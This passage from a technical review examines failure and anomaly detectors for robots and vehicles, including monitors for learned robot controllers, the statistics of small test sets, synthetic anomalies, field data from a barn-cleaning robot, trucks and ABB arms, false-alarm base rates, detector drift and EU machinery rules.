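| OpenVLA, "Object" tasks, simulated | 0.89 | 0.78–0.96 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, "Goal" tasks, simulated | 0.92 | 0.83–0.99 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four tasks, simulated | 0.991 | 0.980–1.000 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot, simulated | 0.58 | 0.50–0.65 | 0.60 |
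| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell, simulated | 0.72 | 0.63–0.81 | 0.63 |
| π0.5, stove, physical robot | 0.70 | 0.44–0.95 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, cups, physical robot | 0.60 | 0.33–0.86 | 0.61 |

Both intervals for the robot include 0.5, so these results are compatible with random guessing. Ahmed and colleagues also tried several variants of the monitor. On the stove task, the average of three monitors had an AUC of 0.84, with an interval of 0.64 to 1.00. It caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised a false alarm on one of the eight successes. On the cups, a different variant did best, with an AUC of 0.70. The team fixed the list of variants before training any of them, but an operator would have to pick one without seeing these results, so 0.84 is probably optimistic.

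To test whether the small number of attempts explained the robot's lower AUC, the team drew random sets of simulated OpenVLA runs that matched the size of the robot data, with 11 failures and 8 successes, or 14 and 8. They scored each set the same way. The median AUC was still 0.86 to 1.00, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 on the robot. They also retrained the robot's monitors on 6, 10 or 14 attempts, and the AUC did not rise with more attempts.

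Ahmed and colleagues blame the way the failures were recorded. The simulated failures continued to the step limit, so 64 to 66 percent of their frames came after the failure began. On the robot, an operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14 percent of the frames came after the failure began.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The robot runs at 20 steps a second, so two seconds is 40 steps. In simulation, the monitors typically raised the alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, so early stopping should have left enough time to detect many failures. It may have done more harm in training, where 11 failures of 40 steps each provide only about 440 abnormal frames. Repeating the test with the simulated failures cut off after 40 steps would show how much this matters. The team also concludes that more attempts would not have helped,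 but 14 are too few to show what 100 would do.

The length of the simulated failures may also have raised their AUCs, the same effect seen in the clock test. The LingBot-VLA results avoid this problem because the team scored only the first six or eight frames of each run. Those AUCs are close to the robot's, but they are hard to interpret because most of the pot failures happened after the scored frames. Ahmed and colleagues compared their monitor with a timer, and the timer raised its alarm 49 to 158 steps after the failure began. The monitor was faster than the timer, but the comparison doesn't measure how much of the monitor's AUC comes from run length.

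Testing a monitor on each attempt after training it on the others can also lower the AUC. Suppose the monitor learns only the share of failures in its training data and uses that as its score. For a failed stove attempt, 10 of the other 18 attempts are failures, so the score is 0.56. For a successful one, 11 of the other 18 are failures, so the score is 0.61. Every success scores higher than every failure, and the AUC is 0 instead of 0.5. This effect matters most when the real signal is weak, so it could have lowered the robot's results more than the reduced simulation's.

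### How much 11 failures can show

A formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the approximate standard error of an AUC, which is the typical size of its sampling error. For an AUC of *A*, measured on *m* failures and *n* successes, it is

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(Q₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(Q₂ − *A*²)] / *mn*

with Q₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and Q₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random failures both score higher than the same success, and Q₂ the chance that one failure scores higher than two random successes.

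For the stove task, *A* = 0.84, *m* = 11 and *n* = 8. This gives Q₁ = 0.724 and Q₂ = 0.767, so

SE² = (0.134 + 0.185 + 0.430) / 88 = 0.0085

and the standard error is 0.09. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.66 to the maximum of 1, which is close to the interval that Ahmed and colleagues calculated by resampling their runs. The lead of 0.84 over the 0.74 of the monitor that reads full vectors is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that the first monitor is better.

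Recording more successes would barely reduce the standard error, which would still be 0.075 with 1,000 successes and the same 11 failures. An interval of plus or minus 0.05 would require about 130 failures and 130 successes.

Detection and false-alarm rates estimated from a few runs are very uncertain. Catching 8 of 11 failures is a true-positive rate of 73 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 39 to 94 percent. For one false alarm in eight successful runs, the interval runs from 0.3 to 53 percent.

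Even a perfect result would prove little. If a monitor's true detection rate is *p*, it catches 11 independent failures in a row with probability *p*¹¹. This probability is 5 percent when *p* is 0.76, so catching all 11 supports only the claim that the rate is at least 76 percent, at 95 percent confidence (one-sided). The same calculation gives the number of failures needed to support higher rates:

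| Detection rate to be shown | Failures needed with no misses | Failures needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

At the stove task's failure rate, collecting 299 failures would take about 520 attempts. A robot that fails once in 100 runs would need about 30,000. Simulation makes it practical to collect that many failures, but many simulated studies still include fewer. On π0.5, MIND caught 76 of 77 simulated failures (99 percent), which supports a detection rate of at least 94 percent.

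These calculations assume that the failures are independent and resemble those the robot will have later. All 11 stove failures involved the lid, and all 14 cup failures came from a single arrangement of the objects. A dozen failures with the same cause may provide little more evidence than two or three with different causes.

The figures also apply only to the kinds of failure in the sample. On the cup task, the best monitor missed all four failures on the first cup but detected all six on the second, so its overall rate of 8 in 14 depends on the mix of failures. Repeating the second-cup failure more times would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show how well the monitor detects failures on the first cup or kinds of failure that nobody has recorded yet.

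### Making failures without breaking a robot

Injecting software faults and staging collisions disturb a running robot. Engineers who need to avoid that can create artificial failures in a simulator or from existing data, but each method assumes something about what real failures look like.

*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-Anomaly-10, a set of simulated anomalies. At a chosen moment in a task, the gripper stays open when it should close, the friction between gripper and object drops to zero, or the robot moves a book towards the wrong compartment. Frames before that moment are labelled normal and later ones abnormal, so the labels are exact and need no manual annotation.

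The detector is a normalising flow, like MVT-Flow, and learns only from successful demonstrations. It checks whether the objects' movement fits the robot's position and the task. Its AUC was 0.931 for the open gripper, 0.920 for the slipping object and 0.968 for the wrong compartment. Its average AUC was 0.931, compared with 0.718 for FAIL-Detect.

These results apply to real failures only if the simulated ones resemble them. Friction that vanishes in an instant produces a much clearer signal than a fingertip that grows smoother over several months. The simulator also gave the detector precise outlines of the objects, which a real camera may not. Zhou and colleagues also ran the detector on a real arm, where it reacted within a tenth of a second when a drawer closed or a ball was moved, but these demonstrations don't establish a detection rate.

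Researchers can also alter real recordings. Pangione, Burroughes and Skilton, in *Variational AutoEncoder to Identify Anomalous Data*, tested a detector on anomalies simulated in real robot data and reached an F1 score of 0.85. Altered recordings keep the noise of the real sensors, but researchers still have to decide how a fault would change the signals.

Oversampling multiplies the few real faults in a data set so that an ordinary classifier doesn't learn to ignore them. It can copy the rare samples or create new ones between them. For instance, it might create (3, 7) from faulty readings of (2, 6) and (4, 8). Creating samples this way assumes that whatever lies between two faults is also a fault, which is doubtful if the two have different causes. On recordings from a component-based robot, using set criteria instead of random selection to choose which samples to multiply improved classification,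 especially with a support vector machine. Pu, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) investigated whether a generative adversarial network could supply the extra fault data for an industrial arm. Such a network learns to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

Oversampling can help a classifier learn, but it adds no evidence about how well the classifier works. If someone copied each of the 19 stove attempts 100 times and put the new totals into the Hanley–McNeil formula, the standard error would fall from 0.09 to 0.009, although nobody had observed another failure. If copies of training failures also end up in the test set, the classifier is tested on failures it has already seen. Counting consecutive readings separately also overstates the evidence, though to a lesser degree. The 1,125 abnormal samples of ToBi's leg-detector fault, taken once a second, amount to only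 about 14 occurrences of an 80-second fault.

Artificial anomalies can be made by negating normal data, which requires no real failures. In *Locally Adaptive One-Class Classifier Fusion with Dynamic ℓp-Norm Constraints*, Nourmohammadi, Yenicesu and colleagues (2024) combined several one-class classifiers and needed abnormal examples to choose the settings. They reversed the signs of half the normal validation data and treated the results as anomalies.

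Whether negating a normal point produces an abnormal one depends on where zero lies. If the normal points run from (1, 1) to (5, 5), negating (5, 5) gives (−5, −5), which is far enough away that almost any detector will flag it. If an engineer first centres the data by subtracting their mean, (3, 3), then (5, 5) becomes (2, 2). Negating that gives (−2, −2), which is where centring puts the normal point (1, 1).

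The negated data made almost no difference. On the book-placing recordings by Thoduka and colleagues, the AUC was 0.8216 with settings chosen on negated data and 0.8211 with settings chosen on normal data alone. Reversing the ranking of one of the test set's 420 pairs of trials would change the AUC by 0.0024, several times that difference.

The fourth method trains the detector on real examples of other anomalies, in the hope that they will help it recognise new ones. Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022) tried this in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, using a small wheeled robot that patrolled corridors. Its camera recorded 16 types of anomaly, most of which the team had arranged, including screws on the floor, people and puddles.

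Their detector is again a normalising flow. Besides the usual training on normal images, it receives a penalty for each pair of a normal and an anomalous image:

penalty = max(0, 100 + score of normal image − score of anomalous image)

If the normal image scores 50 and the anomalous one 120, the penalty is 30. It is zero if the anomalous image scores 150 or more. The penalty pushes known anomalies away from the normal data without assuming that all anomalies look like them.

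With these examples, the flow's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.80. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels reached only 0.73. As few as 64 anomalous images raised the flow's AUC to 0.75, and the gains levelled off after about 1,000. When Mantegazza and colleagues left some anomaly types out of training, the detector improved mostly on the types it had seen. Detection of the other types did not get worse, and it improved slightly once training included more than six types.

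### What failure labels add

Engineers may already have labelled failures from training a learned controller, and *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a good case for using them. Its monitor uses only two numbers calculated from the controller's planned movements, so it needs no camera images or access to the controller's internal features.

The first number is how much a new plan differs from the previous one where they overlap. If the old plan gave a joint the values 2, 3 and 4 for the next three steps, and the new one gives 2, 4 and 6, the mean squared difference is (0 + 1 + 4)/3, or 1.67. A large value means that the controller keeps changing its plan. STAC uses a similar signal. The second number is the overall size of the planned movements, since large corrections often come before a failure.

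A small network with about 24,000 parameters combines these numbers with the elapsed time and the written instruction. It learns from 50 labelled runs per task, in which every step has the label of the run's outcome. The table gives the AUCs over the first quarter of each run, on tasks that were absent from training:

| Controller and simulator | ActProbe (labels) | SAFE-MLP (labels) | logpZO (no labels) | STAC-Single (no labels) |
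|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.714 | 0.589 | 0.583 | 0.652 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.738 | 0.679 | 0.526 | – |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.763 | 0.615 | 0.655 | 0.738 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.738 | 0.710 | 0.672 | 0.660 |

SAFE-MLP is a version of SAFE that reads the controller's internal features, and STAC-Single is a version of STAC that compares consecutive plans without extra sampling. On tasks in the training data, the average AUCs were 0.77 for ActProbe, 0.76 for SAFE-MLP and 0.69 for logpZO, so labels helped on familiar tasks. On new tasks, ActProbe kept most of its advantage, but SAFE-MLP did worse than STAC-Single in two of the three settings where both could run. The choice of signal seems to matter at least as much as the labels.

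Another experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this. They used the disagreement among many sampled plans directly as the score, which gave an AUC of 0.611 on known tasks and 0.684 on new ones. A simple network trained on labelled runs to interpret the same signal reached 0.625 and 0.682. The complete ActProbe, which compares consecutive plans and has a memory of earlier steps, reached 0.697 and 0.721.

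Elapsed time may partly explain ActProbe's lead. If "the first quarter of each run" means a quarter of that run's own length, the scored part ends later in a long failed run than in a short successful one, and a monitor that receives the time could use this difference to tell them apart. This problem doesn't arise if the phrase means a quarter of the time limit.

The evidence from a physical robot is much weaker. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe in simulation and tested it on a humanoid robot with two new tasks. It classified 6 of 12 attempts correctly on the first task and 5 of 12 on the second, compared with 2 and 3 for SAFE-MLP and 0 and 1 for STAC-Single. ActProbe did best, but a monitor that gives the same answer every time can do at least as well, because either always raising an alarm or never raising one must be right in at least 6 of 12 attempts. STAC-Single's 0 of 12 suggests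 that nearly all attempts at the first task ended the same way and that this monitor always gave the opposite answer, in which case a constant answer would have been right almost every time.

ActProbe may be more useful for training in simulation, where a false alarm only restarts a run, than on a production line, where it stops the work. When the team used it to end failing runs early while training a controller in simulation, the controller reached the same success rate with 2.9 times fewer steps.

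### Kinds of anomaly absent from training

ActProbe's new tasks test whether a monitor can handle an unfamiliar job, but the failures may still be of familiar kinds. *RoboVAD* (Dura, Balmuş and Ionescu, 2026) tested new tasks and new kinds of anomaly separately. Its dataset contains 1,078 runs in which a person guided a small arm by remote control, while two synchronized cameras recorded 5.75 hours of video each. Some of the 1,570 anomalies were the operator's mistakes and others were deliberate.

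The training set contains three tasks with cubes, and its anomalies are failed grasps and dropped objects. The test set adds collisions and objects put down wrongly, as well as two new tasks, pouring rice and placing rings on a peg. These are the AUCs for single video frames:

| Method | Training data | Known task, known kind | Known task, new kind | New task, known kind | New task, new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
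| FlowJigsaw-Supervised | Normal and labelled abnormal frames | 0.946 | 0.690 | 0.720 | 0.667 |
| UR-DMU | Runs labelled as a whole | 0.885 | 0.613 | 0.718 | 0.639 |
| FlowJigsaw-SSL | Normal runs only | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.656 | 0.674 |
| Jigsaw-VAD | Normal runs only | 0.641 | 0.517 | 0.669 | 0.576 |

The two FlowJigsaw detectors share most of their design. Both use optical flow, which measures how far each part of the image has moved between frames. The supervised version learns to separate normal from abnormal clips. The other trains only on normal clips, learning three tasks: recognising whether a clip runs forwards or backwards, detecting artificially disturbed motion, and filling in hidden parts of the image. It gives high anomaly scores to clips on which it does these tasks badly. The second task also relies on artificial anomalies, but these are created by disturbing the motion instead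 of reversing signs.

With known tasks and known kinds of anomaly, training with labels raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.946. With new kinds of anomaly, the supervised detector's AUC fell to 0.690, below the 0.796 of the version trained only on normal data. A team that tested only on the kinds of failure in its training set would have chosen the supervised detector and overestimated how well it would detect new kinds.

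The normal-only detector never trained on any anomaly, so every kind was equally new to it. Its rise from 0.736 to 0.796 can only mean that collisions and misplaced objects were easier for it to detect than drops and failed grasps. Jigsaw-VAD also trained only on normal runs, but collisions and misplaced objects were harder for it to detect. Training only on normal data therefore removes the risk of learning the known kinds of anomaly too narrowly, but it doesn't guarantee good results on new kinds.

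When both the task and the kind of anomaly were new, all nine methods that Dura and colleagues tested had AUCs below 0.70 on frames pooled from all runs. When the AUC was calculated for each run and then averaged, UR-DMU's was 0.719.

The drop on new kinds of anomaly seems to contradict the patrol robot's results, where examples of some anomalies did not harm the detection of others. One likely reason for the difference is that the patrol robot's detector kept its model of normal images and added the known anomalies as an extra penalty, while the supervised FlowJigsaw learned only to separate two classes. The patrol robot's training data also covered up to 12 types of anomaly, while RoboVAD's covered only two.

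## Failure records from robots and vehicles in daily use

Companies that run machines every day collect records of real failures. These avoid the doubts about staged or simulated failures, but somebody has to work out afterwards what went wrong and when. Published studies are also scarce. Rhijnsburger's database search in *The Applicability of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Failure Prediction* (2025) found only four related papers for mobile robots.

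### A barn robot that gets lost

Rhijnsburger worked at TU Delft with Lely, a Dutch maker of dairy robots, on the company's Discovery Collector, which cleans manure from barn floors. The robot has a map of the barn and follows fixed routes made up of actions such as driving along a wall or turning. Dirt makes many sensors unreliable in a barn, so the robot estimates its position mainly from the speed of its two wheels and from two ultrasonic sensors that measure the distance to its left and right. It occasionally bumps into a wall to correct the estimate.

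The wheels slip on wet manure, and the robot can mistake a bump against an obstacle for a wall. If it detects that it is in the wrong place, it tries recovery actions. If these don't work, it stops and waits for somebody to drive it back to its charging station. Rhijnsburger tried to predict these stops, excluding hardware failures.

Labelling takes little work because a run counts as a failure if it doesn't end at the station, and as normal if the robot returns without any recovery action. Experts at Lely identified the causes of the failures, which included wheel slip, dirty sensors and low obstacles. In the largest tests, the detector was trained on 178 normal runs (about 73 hours of driving) and tested on 60 normal and 37 failed runs. The data came from six robots on several farms.

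The detector, OmniAnomaly, is a variational autoencoder with a memory of earlier readings. It reads up to 12 signals twice a second. The signals for each wheel are the measured speed, the requested speed and the difference between them. Those for each ultrasonic sensor are the measured distance, the distance expected from the map and the difference between them. To find the expected distance, a program traces three lines from the sensor to the nearest wall on the map and averages the two most similar lengths. If the lines are 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 metres long, the expected distance is 1.05 metres.

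The differences were far more useful than the raw readings. In a small test on one route, where a dirty ultrasonic sensor had caused every failure, the F1 score was 0.44 with raw distances and 1.00 with the differences. The test had 11 normal and four failed runs, so an alarm that was always on would have scored 0.42, only slightly less than the raw distances. A reading of 0.4 metres is normal beside a wall but abnormal in the middle of an aisle, so it is a contextual anomaly there, and the map provides the context.

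The detector raises an alarm on a run if its anomaly score, averaged over the last five minutes, exceeds a threshold. Averaging prevents an alarm at every encounter with a cow, but it also hides short events. If the score is normally 1 and the threshold is 1.5, a ten-second disturbance must score above 16 to raise an alarm.

The table gives averages over ten rounds of training and testing. Rhijnsburger reports all the figures except the false-alarm rates, which follow approximately from the others and the numbers of runs:

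| Signals | True-positive rate | Share of alarms that were correct | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Ultrasonic sensors | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

An alarm that was always on would have an F1 of 0.55 on these runs. Rhijnsburger concludes that the detector would raise too many false alarms for practical use.

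Even these results are somewhat optimistic, because the thresholds were chosen to give the best F1 on labelled runs. Setting them automatically lowered the F1 by 0.08 to 0.58, depending on the data set, and the automatic method also used labels for one of its settings. According to an erratum, the length of the averaging window and the size of the autoencoder's code were chosen using a faulty evaluation that mixed in scores from neighbouring runs. The final results don't contain this error, but other settings might have worked better.

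### How early the warnings came

The lead time is the time between the first alarm and the moment the robot stops. Rhijnsburger charts it for each failed run instead of giving one overall figure, and describes most lead times as relatively high compared with the average route times of 13 to 37 minutes. In the examples, a dirty sensor and repeated slipping triggered the alarm long before the robot stopped, while an obstacle on the route triggered it only just before.

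A long lead time is not always a useful warning. In the slipping example, the score exceeded the threshold twice, and only the first time counted. Nobody had labelled when each cause began, so a false alarm early in a run that later fails counts as an early prediction. FIPER's time-weighted accuracy treats such false alarms the same way.

### Two simpler rules for the same runs

The choice of test runs may have made the failures easier to identify. In the test set, 28 of the 37 failed runs were on routes with no normal runs, and 37 of the 60 normal runs were on two routes with no failures. A detector could therefore do fairly well by responding to differences between routes instead of to the failures themselves.

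For example, a rule that ignored the sensors and flagged every run on a route with an average duration of at least 26 minutes would catch 26 of the 37 failures with four false alarms. Its F1 of 0.78 would be slightly better than the detector's best result. The cut-off relies on hindsight, but so do the detector's thresholds. The comparison doesn't prove that the detector responded to the length of the route, although a longer run gives the five-minute average more chances to exceed the threshold. Results for the four routes with both failed and successful runs would be more informative, but those routes had only nine failures in total.

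The other rule would raise an alarm whenever the robot starts a recovery action, using information its software already has. On these test runs it could not raise a false alarm, because normal runs by definition contain no recovery actions. It might also catch many of the failures, since Rhijnsburger found high anomaly scores in the places where the robot was trying to recover.

In daily use this rule would raise false alarms, because some recoveries succeed. But a run in which the robot recovers and gets home is neither normal nor failed under the study's definitions. Rhijnsburger describes the main difficulty as distinguishing recoverable uncertainty from uncertainty that leads to failure. A test that included successful recoveries would directly measure how well a detector makes this distinction, and would probably give a higher false-alarm rate.

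### Trucks with faults labelled by technicians

The Lely study tested only one kind of detector, so it can't show whether a simpler one would have done as well. *EngineAD* (Hojjati, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared nine one-class methods on data from 25 commercial trucks. The data are similar in form to robot data, with many sensor signals, long normal periods and faults that developed in ordinary use, although an engine doesn't plan movements or handle objects.

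The team recorded data from 13 engine sensors once a second from August to February, including pressure, temperature, fuel rate and engine speed. Technicians studied the sensor traces and maintenance reports and marked periods that showed early signs of a possible fault. These labels are therefore expert opinions about warning signs, whereas Lely's labels record whether the robot got home. The technicians may also have missed faults that left no visible trace, which would count as normal data.

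Hojjati and colleagues cut the recordings into five-minute windows and trained a separate detector for each truck on 70 percent of its normal windows. They tested it on the remaining normal windows and all the abnormal ones. For the methods that needed a threshold, such as k-means and the autoencoder, they used the score that 5 percent of the training windows exceeded. These are the F1 scores of four methods on some of the trucks. Deep SVDD fits a sphere around features learned by a neural network:

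| Truck | K-means | One-class support vector machine | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Average of all 25 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The other five methods also averaged 0.64 or 0.65. K-means with a single centre and the support vector machine each did at least as well as both neural networks on 17 of the 25 trucks. This is a good reason to try the simple methods first, since they are quicker to train and have fewer settings.

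The autoencoder beat k-means on eight trucks, and k-means scored 0.55 or less on all eight. Hojjati and colleagues suggest that networks can learn more complicated patterns of normal operation. The autoencoder may also have done better because it raised more alarms. A network with 2,400 inputs may rebuild its training windows better than new ones, in which case more than 5 percent of new normal windows would exceed the threshold. Extra alarms tend to raise F1 when a detector misses most of the faults and lower it when the detector already finds them, which fits the results. False-alarm rates would show whether this happened, but the comparison uses only F1.

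The differences in F1 between trucks are also hard to interpret. Suppose a detector catches 60 percent of abnormal windows and flags 5 percent of normal ones. Its F1 is 0.73 on a truck with 100 abnormal and 100 normal test windows, but 0.47 on a truck with 100 abnormal and 1,900 normal ones. Some of the range from 0.21 to 0.93 may therefore come from how much of each truck's data was abnormal.

The published data may also lack some evidence of faults. To protect the truck company's information, the team replaced the 13 signals with eight principal components, which keep 95 percent of the variance. The discarded part is small in normal operation, but a fault that breaks the usual relationship between two signals may show up mostly there, and none of the nine methods can recover the discarded part from the eight components.

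### How healthy robots of one model differ

All 25 trucks were the same model and had the same sensors. Machines of one model can still differ when new because of small variations in their parts and assembly. *Anomaly detection algorithm keeps robots in the pink* (Sen, Vardhan and Mutzl) describes how the robot maker ABB measures these differences using several years of factory inspection records.

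ABB's program separates slow from fast changes in signals such as torque, position and speed, and calculates features from their frequencies. It then uses PCA to turn these features into an anomaly score for each robot. The records might include faulty robots, so the program repeats the calculation with many small, randomly chosen groups of robots and combines the results by voting. If 1 percent of robots were faulty and each group had 20 robots, about 82 percent of the groups would contain no faulty robots.

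Most robots had scores in a normal range, but scores varied slightly more for one robot type than for another, so ABB trains a separate model for each type. The program flagged five robots of the first type, two of which were known to be faulty, and one of the second type, which turned out to be faulty. Sen and colleagues give no error rates and don't say what was wrong with the other three robots of the first type.

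Healthy robots of the same model can have different anomaly scores, which limits what a shared threshold can detect. Suppose healthy robots score between 1 and 4, and the threshold is 5. If a robot that has always scored 1 starts scoring 4, it stays below the threshold, but comparing it with its own history would reveal the change. A robot that left the factory with a defect and has always scored 7 looks normal by its own history, so only a comparison with other robots reveals the defect. An operator with several robots of one model can make both comparisons.

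Sen and colleagues also describe a robot that they compared with its own assumed normal behaviour over a year. Its score exceeded the threshold in April 2016 and rose much further in May. Oil from the affected joint contained a lot of metal particles, which came from a completely worn-out gearbox. After ABB replaced the gearbox in late June, the score returned to normal. This is much better evidence about wear than a test with foam strapped to a joint, but it is a single success that the manufacturer chose to publish.

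### False alarms when failures are rare

In the Lely test set, 38 percent of the runs ended in failure. A robot that failed so often in service would be of little use to a farmer, and the share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common failures are. If a share *p* of runs fails, *t* is the true-positive rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

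Suppose one run in 1,000 fails, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In 100,000 runs there are 100 failures, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal runs. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2 percent. The table compares this detector with the Lely detector that used the ultrasonic sensors:

| Share of runs that fail | Correct alarms, 95% true-positive and 5% false-alarm rate | Correct alarms, Lely detector |
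|---|---|---|
| 38% | 92% | 78% |
| 10% | 68% | 39% |
| 1% | 16% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.6% |

If one run in 1,000 fails, the first detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent for half of its alarms to be correct. Conformal calibration needs at least 999 normal runs to guarantee a rate that low. A robot in daily use can provide that many runs much more easily than a laboratory can.

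Frequent checks make the problem worse. At the 1.1 percent false-alarm rate measured on ToBi, a check every second flags about 40 seconds of each normal hour. An engineer could require three flagged seconds in a row before an alarm sounds. If false alarms were independent, this rule would reduce them to about one every 200 hours, but they tend to cluster, so the improvement would be much smaller. The detector would also miss any fault that lasted less than three seconds.

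Whether a low share of correct alarms is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If 1 percent of Lely's runs failed, about one alarm in 18 would be correct. If the robot responded to each alarm by taking a minute to drive to a wall and correct its position, it would spend 18 minutes for each failure predicted. That could be worthwhile if it kept the robot from standing still for hours. But if each alarm sent the farmer to the barn, the farmer would make 18 trips to avoid one failure that would have required only one. Rhijnsburger did not test whether the robot could use a warning to avoid getting lost.

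### When normal behaviour changes

These calculations assume that the false-alarm rate stays the same, which is unlikely over months of service. Wear raises friction, and a repair may lower it or introduce a part that behaves slightly differently. A software update can change how fast an arm accelerates or how often a program sends messages. A new task may involve speeds and loads that the training data don't contain.

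The truck recordings run from summer into winter, so engine temperatures probably changed over the six months. If the training windows came from the whole period, the detectors were trained on data from both warm and cold weather. Detecting anomalies would be harder for an operator who trained a detector in August and used it in February.

The usual remedy is to retrain the detector on recent data. ABB moved its training from a laptop to a cloud service, which cut the time per robot type from about two days to one hour. Sen and colleagues report that more frequent retraining improved the inspections.

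Hornung and colleagues pointed out that retraining a detector on a robot's own recent data can hide a slow fault. Suppose a healthy joint needs 50 newton metres of torque for a certain movement, wear adds 0.5 newton metres a week, and the alarm sounds at 6 newton metres above the normal value. A detector that keeps its original training data raises the alarm after about 12 weeks. If an engineer instead retrains it every week on the previous four weeks, the training data are on average 2.5 weeks old. The detector then compares the current torque with a normal value only 1.25 newton metres lower, so it never raises an alarm, even though the joint needs 76 newton metres after a year.

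In general, such a detector can respond only to the wear that has built up since the average date of its training data. In this example, the training data would have to be more than 12 weeks old on average for the wear to trigger the alarm. Older data make slow faults easier to detect but lead to more false alarms after harmless changes.

Engineers can reduce this conflict by keeping a detector from a time when an inspection had found the robot healthy, and running it beside the retrained one. If only the old detector raises an alarm, the robot has changed slowly and somebody should find out why. After a repair or an update, engineers can record a new reference once they have checked the robot. They need to check it even if it has not failed, because a Lely robot with a slowly fouling sensor may complete many runs, all counted as normal, before it gets lost.

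ABB's factory inspections avoid part of this problem because the training data come from newly built robots, which have no wear from service. Retraining on these data can't make the detector treat a worn gearbox as normal. However, if each month's robots were slightly worse than the last, retraining could make it treat the gradual decline in production quality as normal.

### Reliability aids and safety functions

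The Lely detector is a reliability aid meant to reduce downtime. If it misses a failure, the farmer has to fetch the robot, as before. A safety function protects people or property, so somebody may get hurt if it misses an event. A detector that stops an arm before it crushes a hand has a safety function, even if it uses the same neural network as one that predicts gearbox repairs.

European law makes a similar distinction in its definition of a safety component, which helps to determine whether an AI system counts as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended this definition in July 2026. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A system intended only for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency does not fulfil a safety function, and building it into a regulated machine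 does not by itself change this.

The definition also covers components whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever their purpose. A maintenance detector that only alerts a technician would probably fall outside it. If the same detector could make a heavy arm brake or change course near people, the manufacturer would have to consider whether a false alarm could cause an injury.

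Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 sets the safety rules for machinery. It applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page by Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA). Older documents may give 14 January, which was later corrected. The machine-safety company IBF Solutions describes the correction.

Two rules in the EU's machinery regulation matter for a detector with a safety function. First, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. This seems to include a detector that keeps retraining itself in service and stops the robot to protect people. Second, data must be stored each time the software of a safety function makes a decision,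 according to *The new machinery regulation is published*, by the farm-machinery association CEMA.

The European Union's 2026 amendment requires the European Commission to add more detailed rules on AI to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Lely detector would be a poor candidate for a safety function under any such rules because it missed about a quarter of the failures in its test. Showing a detection rate of 99 percent would take about 300 failures without a miss.
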